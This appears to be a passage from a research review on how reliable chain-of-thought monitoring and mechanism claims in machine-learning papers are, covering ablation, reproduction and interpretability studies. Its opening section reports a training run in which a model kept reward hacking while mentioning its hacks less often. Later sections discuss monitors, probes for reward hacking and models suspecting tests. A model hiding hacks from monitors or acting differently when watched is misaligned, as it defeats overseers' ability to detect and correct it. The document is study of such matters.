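Training can also weaken the completeness claim in a model whose reasoning was fairly open at first. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives further details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

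Over the run, hacking-related terms appeared 61 per cent less often in the text, which was the measure of how openly the model discussed shortcuts. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while those mentioned in the text fell only from 89 to 80. So most of the 61 per cent drop came from the model using fewer suspicious words, and someone who tracked only those words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

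Google also ran a comparison in which the training signal no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although this is only one pair of runs. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Even without the penalty, the figures count against the completeness claim, because the text already left out about one hack in nine at the start. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), both cited by Du and colleagues, similarly found that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. But nearly two thirds of the hacks in Google's run still appeared in the text at the end, so reading it would have caught many of them.

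### Is the text needed, or does the work happen inside?

The best argument for trusting written reasoning on hard problems is that a transformer must write down intermediate results when a calculation has more successive stages than the model has layers. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can use the results of earlier ones through attention, but a result that first appears in a late layer is available only to the layers after it. To use that result from the first layer again, the model has to write it down and read it back as a token.

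The dependence claim should hold on such problems, and a reader should be able to find at least the intermediate results in the chain of thought. Du and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

However, a model may need to write down its calculations without needing to write down its motives. It may need hundreds of written steps to build a program, but could decide to special-case a test in only one. Google's silent hacks are consistent with some misconduct being easy enough to leave out. The argument also assumes that the model writes its intermediate results in a form people can understand, which is why paraphrasing tests matter.

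Wang starts from the opposite view, that reasoning happens mainly in internal states and the text shows only part of it. He compares this with two rival views, one in which reasoning depends mainly on the written steps and one in which it depends mainly on extra computation, whatever its form. In the studies he reviews, internal states indicated whether an answer would be correct before the text reached it, and adjusting a few internal features improved reasoning without any written steps. He also cites Coconut's success on search problems, but this is weak support because the model kept its advantage on ProsQA without its latent tokens.

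Written text can still matter when a model's internal state already contains what it is about to write. For example, a model might have a subtotal in its internal state shortly before writing it and still need the written subtotal to finish the sum. Wang calls his view a default that further evidence could overturn, and accepts that the reasoning can depend on the text when a task forces the model to use it.

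To separate the three views, researchers would have to vary the text, the internal states and the amount of computation independently. They could change a written intermediate result while holding the earlier internal states fixed, then change the internal representation of the same result while leaving the text alone. If the answer changes with the text, the model is using the written steps. If it changes with the internal representation, Wang's view is right for that task. If replacing the steps with the same number of filler tokens preserves accuracy, the extra computation was enough. Repeating the tests on problems with increasing numbers of successive stages would show whether dependence on the text grows with difficulty, as the argument from layers predicts.

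Tests of chain-of-thought monitoring should vary the difficulty of the misconduct separately from the difficulty of the task, because a model that has to write out a hard but honest calculation may still be able to cheat without mentioning it.

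## How often claims survive, and what the counts can show

A base rate is the share of all claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. A reader who knew the base rate for mechanism claims could start from it when judging a new paper, then adjust for the evidence. To measure it, researchers would first have to define a population, such as every mechanism claim in the papers that one conference accepted in one year. They would have to sample claims at random, because otherwise the sample could favor claims that are famous, doubted or convenient to examine. They would also have to test every claim the same way, for example by retraining the model without the component and again with only its stated function disabled, with the margin and number of runs fixed beforehand. Claims they couldn't test would stay in the total as unknowns.

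Several groups have made similar counts, but none drew mechanism claims at random and tested them all in the same way. Most counted performance claims, but their figures still set an upper limit on how many mechanism claims survive. A mechanism claim survives only if the component helps, so for any set of components tested in one setting, the share of mechanism claims that survive there can't be higher than the share of components that help.

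### Do published components still help?

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase and trained them all with the same settings. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Of 51 variants, 15 finished training with a lower loss than the standard transformer, but 8 of those had more parameters. Of the 20 variants with the same number of parameters and operations as the standard model, 7 had a lower loss.

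Even 7 of 20 overstates the number of distinct ideas, because five of the seven were versions of the gated linear unit, in which one part of a layer scales the output of another. A sixth simply used 18 thinner layers instead of 12, and its advantage of 0.007 was only slightly larger than the difference of about 0.005 between short runs of the standard model.

Some of the changes may have performed worse because the settings were fixed. Narang and colleagues tested this by trying 25 configurations of one change, the Universal Transformer. Tuning lowered its early-training loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code, and all six who replied approved it. Coding errors therefore probably don't explain most of the failures, but one tuning experiment is weak evidence about whether tuning would have helped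 the other changes.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 other changes, using models with 1.2 billion parameters. (They count 20 because they include the unmodified baseline.) They measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks instead of relying on the loss. The loss alone would have understated the harm from one change to attention, which raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered accuracy by 16 points.

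The number of the 19 changes that helped depends on how strictly we correct for chance. Six beat the baseline by more than twice the standard deviation between baseline runs, but with 19 comparisons, some will look good by chance. Five of the six remained after a moderate correction for this, and two remained after the strictest, the Bonferroni correction. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, leaving only Softpick.

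Softpick's own result is less certain than that suggests. The main test treated the variation between runs as known exactly, although it was estimated from three baseline runs. A direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gave p = 0.0053. The Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons raises this to 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. However, most of the changes were run only once, so some of those that failed the test may bring small real gains.

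Softpick also illustrates the difference between a performance claim and a mechanism claim. It sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and its designers reported that this eliminates attention sinks, which are positions that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the model scores higher but did not establish that eliminating the sinks caused the improvement.

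*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests memory and planning, two of the functions that designers most often claim for new components. It reports 4,016 runs of an agent that enters data-science competitions. The agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and revises the code, for up to ten rounds. The researchers switched five parts on or off. The maximum score is 100.

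| Version of the agent | 75 past competitions | 25 competitions in a newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: one agent, ten rounds, retrieval | 52.4 | 81.3 |
| One round, no feedback | 18.7 | 47.2 |
| Several specialized agents | 44.1 | 72.8 |
| Memory added | 53.8 | 82.1 |
| Planning added | 53.1 | 81.9 |
| Retrieval of documents and similar solutions removed | 41.2 | – |

Memory and planning made no significant difference, and dividing the work among several agents lowered the score. The memory was a structured log of earlier experiments, and the researchers tested whether it helped an agent that already had the raw context. An agent that could not see its history might gain much more from the log.

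The largest effect is the hardest to interpret because the comparison varied both feedback and computation. Ten rounds used 17.6 million tokens per run, while one round used 2.1 million. A matched control would keep the best of ten attempts made without seeing any results. The lay summary of *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* attributes the gain mostly to repairing buggy first drafts. That is plausible, since more than half of the gain came by the third round, but keeping the best of ten blind attempts would also produce fewer complete failures than making one.

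Two of the five parts helped, two made little difference and one did harm. These proportions don't measure how often published claims survive, because the researchers chose parts that many agents share and built their own version of each.

### Rerunning published experiments

Other groups have rerun papers' own experiments to check the results. In July 2026 SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, the top 0.7 per cent of submissions. SAI completed its checks on 105 of them, according to 机器之心's Chinese article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more", 2026). For 34 papers, it reproduced more than 40 per cent of the claims, and for only 8 did it reproduce more than 80 per cent.

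These figures are weaker evidence of false claims than they seem. The median paper's score rose from 28 to 30 per cent to between 42 and 50 per cent when SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Many of the remaining failures came from missing files, incomplete instructions or broken software. Four papers depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn. A few discrepancies were more serious. One paper claimed that its method trains only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but training had changed 6.31 per cent in the released version.

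Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger check of the same conference, a challenge run by the company Hugging Face in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. Automated judges confirmed at least one claim in 51 per cent of the papers and all of them in 266, or 12 per cent. In 23 per cent, at least one claim was refuted or disputed. The 12 per cent is closer to SAI's 8 in 105 (7.6 per cent) than the more favourable 51 per cent, which required only one confirmed claim per paper.

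Such checks can themselves be unreliable. In the challenge, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some supposed refutations turned out to be wrong. The papers were also not a random sample, because Hugging Face invited entrants to pick a paper that interested them. In one confirmed error that bears directly on mechanisms, a paper's code used a different loss function from the one in its theory, so the theory as written did not describe what the loss in the code did for the model.

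Low reproduction rates can also reflect the limits of whoever attempts the reproduction. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. The best agent reproduced 41 per cent of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, and 27 per cent of those with code and data but no trained models. For papers released without code, the best rate was 15 per cent.

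Many of the failures were clearly the agents' fault. In 63 attempts, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of their computing budget. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the permitted range. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the agent, ordinary variation or the paper was to blame in those cases. They also cite Edward Raff, who in 2019 reported reproducing 162 of 255 papers, or 64 per cent, without using the original authors' code. Raff tested different papers and used his own standard of success, but the gap between his 64 per cent and the agents' 15 per cent suggests that a skilled person would have succeeded in many of the attempts where the agents failed.

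*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* describes a smaller replication study of 30 highly cited papers. The researchers dropped 8 because they could not get the data or hardware. They reproduced 6 of the other 22 fully and 5 in part. Papers that shared both code and data were reproduced much more often than the rest.

None of these reruns tested an explanation. By their standards, the 2015 batch normalization paper could count as fully reproduced.

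A finding can also be correct when published and stop being true later. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It estimated that 44 per cent had expired, meaning the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. Another 34 per cent had weakened, 16 per cent persisted and 6 per cent had grown stronger.

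Most of the expired findings described failures that newer models no longer make. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT fabricated 55 per cent of the references in its literature reviews, while recent models rarely fabricate any. The original researchers were not wrong about the model they tested, so the 44 per cent measures how fast models change and should not be counted among refuted claims. It is still a reason to repeat old ablations, since much of the evidence on attention heads and latent tokens comes from GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

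### Twenty-one explanations from eight cases

Researchers have tested papers' explanations only case by case. The table lists 21 mechanism claims from eight cases that later researchers examined closely, with the most direct test of each claim.

| Case | Claim | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | It reduces internal covariate shift | Put the instability back with noise | Wrong explanation |
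| | It smooths the loss surface | Measured curvature with and without it | Survives in part |
| | It makes deep ResNets trainable by shrinking residual branches | Shrank the branches by other means | Survives |
| Reinforcement learning | Clipping made PPO better than TRPO | Swapped code details between the two; removed clipping | Survives in part |
| | Rewards help by identifying correct answers | Rewarded answers at random | Survives in part |
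| Auxiliary losses | Next-sentence prediction teaches how sentences relate | Retrained without the loss and its paired inputs | Unneeded |
| | Contrastive losses work by raising mutual information | Held mutual information constant | Wrong explanation |
| | CURL's loss gives robots better representations | Kept only the altered images | Unneeded |
| | Multi-token prediction teaches planning | Compared training objectives on puzzles and text | Survives in part |
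| Attention heads | Each of the many heads does necessary work | Removed heads singly and together | Survives in part |
| | Attention weights show what a prediction relied on | Changed the weights | Survives in part |
| | Induction heads copy earlier text | Retrained without the copying signal | Survives |
| | Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Removed them from 12 models | Survives in part |
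| Test-time memory | The inner network helps by storing key–value pairs | Removed its refinements and retrained | Survives in part |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | A slow planner directs a fast worker | Replaced both with a plain transformer | Unneeded |
| | Repeated passes gradually refine the answer | Followed single puzzles pass by pass | Survives in part |
| Latent reasoning tokens | Coconut's tokens search a graph | Removed them | Unneeded |
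| | CODI's tokens store intermediate results | Removed and restored them; compared pause tokens | Survives in part |
| | Visual tokens work as mental images | Substituted unrelated pictures | Unneeded |
| Written reasoning | The answer depends on the written steps | Cut, corrupted or replaced the steps | Survives in part |
| | Search traces teach a maze model to search | Trained on traces from other mazes | Wrong explanation |

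Two of the 21 claims survived, 11 survived in part and 8 failed. In 5 of the 8 failures, the model could do without the component, and in the other 3 the component helped for a different reason.

The tally depends on how one divides the claims. Of the first claims in the eight cases, four survived in part, four failed and none survived whole. Two other claims did survive whole, but both are narrow. One is about a single family of networks, and the other is about what certain heads do, not how much of a model's ability they explain. Narrow claims survive more easily, so splitting broad claims into narrow ones could improve the tally.

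"Survives in part" also covers very different results. Correct rewards do teach some models which answers are right, and for those models the original account needs little revision. For the test-time memory modules, most of the refinements that designers had justified by better storage did not help. The share of claims that held up is 62 per cent if every partial survival counts as a success, and 10 per cent if only full survival does.

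### Why the eight cases are not a sample

Researchers retest an explanation when the component is famous or the explanation looks doubtful, so the retested claims are not a random sample. A paper showing that a well-known explanation is wrong is also easier to publish than one showing that it is right. Both biases make the failure rate in published retests higher than it would be for claims in general.

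A simple formula shows how strong the effect can be. Let f be the true share of claims that would fail, and F the share of failures among published retests. If every test gives the right verdict, then

F / (1 − F) = r · p · f / (1 − f)

where r is how many times likelier researchers are to retest a false claim than a true one, and p is how many times likelier a refutation is to reach publication than a confirmation. Suppose both are 2. If half of all claims are false, 80 per cent of published retests will report a failure. If both are 4, the published figure will be 80 per cent even though only one claim in five is false. No one has measured r or p for mechanism claims.

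Selection can also work in the other direction. Many people have used the famous components and found that they help, which is not true of obscure ones. In most of the eight cases, the component or method raised the score, whatever the reason, but most of the published changes that Narang and colleagues retested did not help. Claims that nobody has retested may therefore fail more often than the famous ones.

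Without some assumption about selection, the published verdicts say almost nothing about the rest. Suppose a field has produced 100 claims, researchers have retested 10, and 8 of those failed. If all 90 untested claims are true, the overall failure rate is 8 per cent. If all 90 are false, it is 98 per cent. In general, if researchers have tested a share t of the claims and a share k of those failed, the true rate satisfies

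t·k ≤ f ≤ t·k + (1 − t)

The gap between the limits is 1 − t, the share of claims not tested. Testing the same ten claims more carefully could correct k but would not narrow the gap.

If the ten claims had been a random sample, 8 failures would put the true failure rate between about 44 and 97 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That range is wide, but its width would depend on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of claims left untested. With 50 failures in a random sample of 100, the range would be about 40 to 60 per cent.

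Of 168 oral papers, SAI reproduced more than 80 per cent of the claims in 8 and did not finish checking 63. The share that meets that standard could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if none of those 63 do, to 42 per cent, if all of them do. The reported 50 per cent success rate for highly cited papers excludes 8 of the 30, which the researchers dropped. The rate would be 37 per cent if all 8 had failed and 63 per cent if all had succeeded.

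Only a tiny share of mechanism claims has been tested. The 21 in the table come from more than a decade of work, while NeurIPS 2025 alone had at least 3,414 papers. The overall failure rate could therefore be almost anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and any single figure would be a guess. However, several explanations that researchers repeated for years failed the first time someone disabled the stated function, so wide acceptance of an explanation is poor evidence that it is true.

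### Why papers carry untested explanations

Claims about why a component helps are easy to write but can be expensive to test. Using Google's public cloud prices, SAI estimated that rerunning one of the ICML papers in full would cost a median of about $8,900. For 17 papers the estimate was above $100,000, and for one it was nearly $2.2 million. A proper test of a mechanism costs more than a rerun, because it needs a matched control and several training runs of each version.

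A control's result is also more likely to hurt the authors than to help them. If it shows that a new memory module works only because it adds parameters, the paper's contribution is reduced to a slightly larger network. If it confirms the claim, the authors have paid for evidence that many reviewers would not have required.

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2026) collected reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large conference, from 2023 to 2025. Nearly half of the submissions had at least one review that mentioned ablation. The paper then examined 300 submissions for which a reviewer had proposed a specific missing ablation. ICLR accepted 31 per cent of them, the same as its overall rate.

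A missing ablation does not seem to keep a paper from being accepted, though this comparison can't prove it. Some authors may have added the experiment before the final decision, and reviewers may ask for ablations more often when they already take a paper seriously. Most requested ablations also test whether a component helps rather than why, so a paper can satisfy its reviewers and still have no evidence for its explanation.

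机器之心 repeats a common complaint that researchers benefit from bad work and face almost no consequences for it after publication. Papers at the main conferences count towards admission to doctoral programmes, academic posts and jobs at AI companies, and conferences rarely reopen a paper when someone cannot reproduce it. This is commentary, with no data on how often researchers suffer for an error, but it fits Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint that later papers repeat speculation as fact.

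Researchers sometimes have an incentive to retest their own claims. The three researchers who introduced CURL helped to show within weeks that its auxiliary loss was largely unnecessary, and they gained a simpler method with better scores. A retest is attractive when it produces something people want to use. It is least attractive when it only confirms the published account, and a fair count would need more of those confirmations. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that reproducibility has become an official track of the conference, which gives retests a recognised place to appear. The track would reduce the bias only if it accepted confirmations as readily as refutations.

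### Could automated ablation supply a sample?

If software could run the tests easily, researchers could retest claims drawn at random instead of needing a special reason to retest each one. RECLAIM comes close to this design. Salunkhe and colleagues started with the 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers that had public preprints and had software classify a sample of 1,000. They set the target and the standard of success for each paper before any agent began. They also reported how common each level of released material was, so the results can be reweighted to represent the conference. With that reweighting, the strongest agent would reproduce about 30 per cent of eligible papers. This estimate is rough because they favoured less demanding experiments when choosing the final 100 papers.

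The same approach could make mechanism tests affordable. Salunkhe and colleagues looked for the cheapest published experiment that still supported each paper's central claim, and allowed an average of about 26 hours per paper on a high-end GPU. At their price of $2 an hour, testing 100 papers with three versions of each model and ten runs per version would cost about $150,000. The actual cost would be higher, because a third of their papers came with trained models that the agents only had to evaluate, and ablations would require training those models from scratch. Limiting the sample to cheap experiments would exclude the largest models.

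Choosing the right test is harder to automate than running it. Abramovich and Chechik gave language models the method sections of published papers and asked them to propose ablations. They also gave models complete submissions and asked which ablations were missing. The best system found 38 per cent of the ablations that the authors had run or the reviewers had requested. On ten of the tasks that used method sections, people had an F1 score of 0.65 and the best model 0.42. F1 combines the share of proposals that were correct with the share of real ablations found. The results date from February 2026, and newer models may well do better.

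A higher score on this benchmark would not necessarily mean that a model designs better tests of mechanisms. The first task rewards a model for proposing what the authors did, and authors often test only whether a component helps. A model that proposed a stricter control the authors had overlooked would get no credit. A better measure would compare the model's proposals with tests that settled a dispute, such as adding noise after batch normalization or swapping the maze traces.

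Automated tests also need a safeguard against false refutations. An agent that codes a component badly will find that removing it does no harm. Agents should first reproduce the original gain, and record the claim as untested if they can't. At present success rates, many claims would remain untested. Suppose agents reproduced the gain for 30 of 100 sampled claims and found that 15 of those explanations failed. The failure rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent, depending on the 70 untested claims.

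Better agents would narrow that range. Salunkhe and colleagues did not use the best available agents in RECLAIM, leaving out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. Even with better agents, someone would need to check the results they report. The four agents reported 128 successful reproductions in total, while the automated auditor confirmed 73. The strongest agent reported 19, fewer than the 27 the auditor confirmed. The auditor mostly agreed with human graders, but an error rate that is acceptable for ranking agents could distort a base rate. People would have to recheck a random subset of the verdicts, including the confirmations, to estimate how often the auditor was wrong in each direction.

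Agents can already remove parts of a model and retrain it without much help, as Xia and colleagues showed with their cell-biology models. To estimate how often claims survive, an agent would have to test the randomly drawn claims instead of looking for the largest effects, and its operators would have to publish every verdict, including the unremarkable ones.

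## What the record implies for safety claims about mechanisms

Some claims that an AI system is safe are based only on its behaviour. If a model deletes no files without permission in 1,000 test tasks, its developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would delete files without permission in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar tasks. The developer doesn't need to know why the model behaves this way. But the figure covers only similar tasks, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

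Monitoring applies the same approach to deployed systems. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer from Britain's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

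Developers need a mechanism claim when they draw conclusions about cases they haven't tested. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. The claim that the probes catch known hacks is a performance claim, which labelled examples can test. The title makes the stronger claim that models know when they are cheating. If the probes respond to that knowledge, they should also catch new kinds of cheating, but they may not if they respond to something that merely tends to accompany today's hacks, such as the vocabulary of test files.

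Claims about training also divide into claims about performance and claims about mechanism. Anthropic says that *Model Spec Midtraining* trains models to understand their "model spec", a document that sets out how they should behave, and that this improves how they generalise from later safety training. Better generalisation is the performance claim, and understanding is the proposed mechanism. The mechanism matters to anyone who expects the model to apply the document in situations that no test covered.

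### Assumptions behind causal claims

Most claims about internal mechanisms come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does in terms of its parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu audited how ten of the field's papers support such claims. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment's result would establish the stated cause.

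In activation patching, researchers copy an internal value from one run of a model into another. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model uses that value to produce its answer. This follows only if the copied value has not activated a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching can activate such pathways.

| What the audit coded | Yes | Partly | No |
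|---|---|---|---|
| The abstract makes a causal claim and gives its basis | 0 | – | 10 |
| The paper states its identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| It tests something that could prove the claim false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| It keeps validation scores separate from assumptions | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The zero in the second row partly reflects format, because a "yes" required a dedicated section. Six papers discussed at least some of their assumptions. The last row concerns papers that treat a good score, such as how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's output, as if it established the cause. The two papers that avoided this both studied how interpretability methods fail.

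Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the field. They added an audit of 30 papers with two coders and again found no dedicated section. But those coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, so they could not tell whether the main text contained such a section, and their finding adds almost no evidence. The audit's count of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

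One unstated assumption that failed is that a sparse autoencoder's features depend only on the model it is trained on. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many "features", few of them active at once. Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, and about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. A feature said to represent deception may therefore depend on the size of the autoencoder as well as on the model.

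### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, reports the same kind of error in research on neural networks.

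The simplest demonstration used a copy of BERT with random parameters, so it had learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs that it distinguished positive from negative ones. Some of its internal measurements correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a probe could predict sentiment to some extent.

The correlations again come from uncorrected comparisons, and a standard correction removes them. The probe probably succeeds because even a random network gives different words different vectors, which lets the probe learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. Its success shows that sentiment can be decoded from the network, which is much weaker than showing that the network computes sentiment.

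More elaborate methods have also produced plausible explanations of random networks. Méloux and colleagues cite examples for sparse autoencoders, maps of which pixels influenced an image classifier, and methods that match a network's parts to the steps of an algorithm. The last group is the most worrying because those methods intervene on the network, which should make them less likely to produce false explanations.

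The obvious control is to run the same analysis on networks with random parameters and count a finding only if the trained network's result clearly exceeds theirs. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level, because the smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1). When Méloux and colleagues applied this control to probes, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially.

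They call this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. They define the error of an explanation e as

L(e) = E[ D( q(C), S_e(q) ) ]

Here q is a question about the network C, such as what it would output if one part were held at zero. q(C) is the true answer, S_e(q) is the answer the explanation predicts, D measures the difference, and E averages over the questions. If two explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers cannot tell from the experiment which is right. For example, when two parts can each do the same job, "part A does it" and "part B does it" can fit equally well, so researchers also have to ask what happens when both are missing.

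### Finding a fact and changing it

Interpretability researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by changing it at that location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the two go together. They located facts with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of". In this example the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original internal values in a few layers at a time:

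tracing effect = p(correct answer | noise, values restored) − p(correct answer | noise)

A large tracing effect at a layer suggests that the layer stores the fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying one layer at a time. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

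Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

A ceiling effect may explain part of this result. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they used other editing methods and measures, so a ceiling is less likely to be the whole explanation. In any case, if an edit succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

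Causal tracing predicted editing success somewhat better when the editing task was changed to match it, by adding the same noise and trying to restore the correct answer. Even then, the choice of layer was a much better predictor. Causal tracing may therefore measure something real about how information flows through the model, even if engineers can't use it to decide where to intervene.

Later evidence was mixed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that some ways of locating facts do help with editing them. Edits to the parts where a model looks up a fact were more robust than edits to the parts that turn the fact into an output, because they stopped the information from reaching later layers in any format. That study measured how robust the edits were, while ROME's main score measures only whether the new answer becomes likely, so both results can be correct.

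Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case in which strong evidence for where a model represents a concept was misleading. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B as the place where the model represents truthfulness. Shifting the outputs of those heads made its answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the chosen heads did far better than 16 random sets of heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

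The researchers then used training instead of a fixed formula to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. The trained edits at the chosen heads worked about as well as adjusting all the heads, but so did trained edits at random heads. Of 24 heads tested individually, five were equally effective, and probes had picked out none of them. The first comparison had favoured the chosen heads because of how the researchers constructed the edit.

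The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. A trained edit can also add a behaviour at a location that normally has nothing to do with it, so a successful edit does not establish where the model normally produces that behaviour. Likewise, if amplifying a feature makes a model more honest, that does not establish that the model's honesty normally depends on that feature.

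### Removing every combination

A stricter test requires an explanation to survive the removal of everything it treats as irrelevant, in any combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into a method for splitting a model's parameters into small pieces. For each input, a second network predicts which pieces matter. Researchers should then be able to weaken or delete any of the others, in any combination, without changing the output.

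Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once is a weaker test than removing every combination of them. Two pieces might push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Deleting both would change nothing, so both would look unimportant, but deleting either one alone would change the output. Testing every combination also catches pieces that act as backups for each other.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. The others can be combined in roughly 10²⁹⁴⁰ ways, too many to test, so the researchers tried random combinations and used an optimizer to search for the most damaging ones. The table shows how far the output moved from the original model's as the search ran longer.

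| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Random removals, where most ablation studies would stop, did limited damage, raising the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The decomposition partly held up against 20 steps of search for damaging combinations, but it had clearly failed by 160, so some of the supposedly unimportant pieces mattered when removed in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, and an optimizer can find combinations that would never arise in normal use. The search is still informative for a safety claim because it measures how much searching it takes to break the explanation.

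### Turning internal activity into text

AI companies already use interpretability tools whose explanations are only partly reliable. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks fully to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that developers may catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

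Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described one such tool. It consists of two language models. The first turns a vector of activations h into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model for texts that lead to a good reconstruction ĥ. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

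FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average vector. The tool reached 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, and the tool sometimes invents details. Given a passage about a dynasty, it might name a king the passage never mentions. Anyone can catch that error by checking the passage, but a statement about what the model believes is harder to check because nobody can observe the belief.

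Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence that the tool can detect when a model suspects a test. The tool's texts mentioned such suspicion more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. One would expect this pattern if the tool reads the model's suspicions, but also if the activations record only that a conversation looks artificial and the tool describes this as suspicion.

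When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the tool's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. The represented plan evidently influences the output, though Wang and Veitch's results make a successful edit weaker evidence than it seems.

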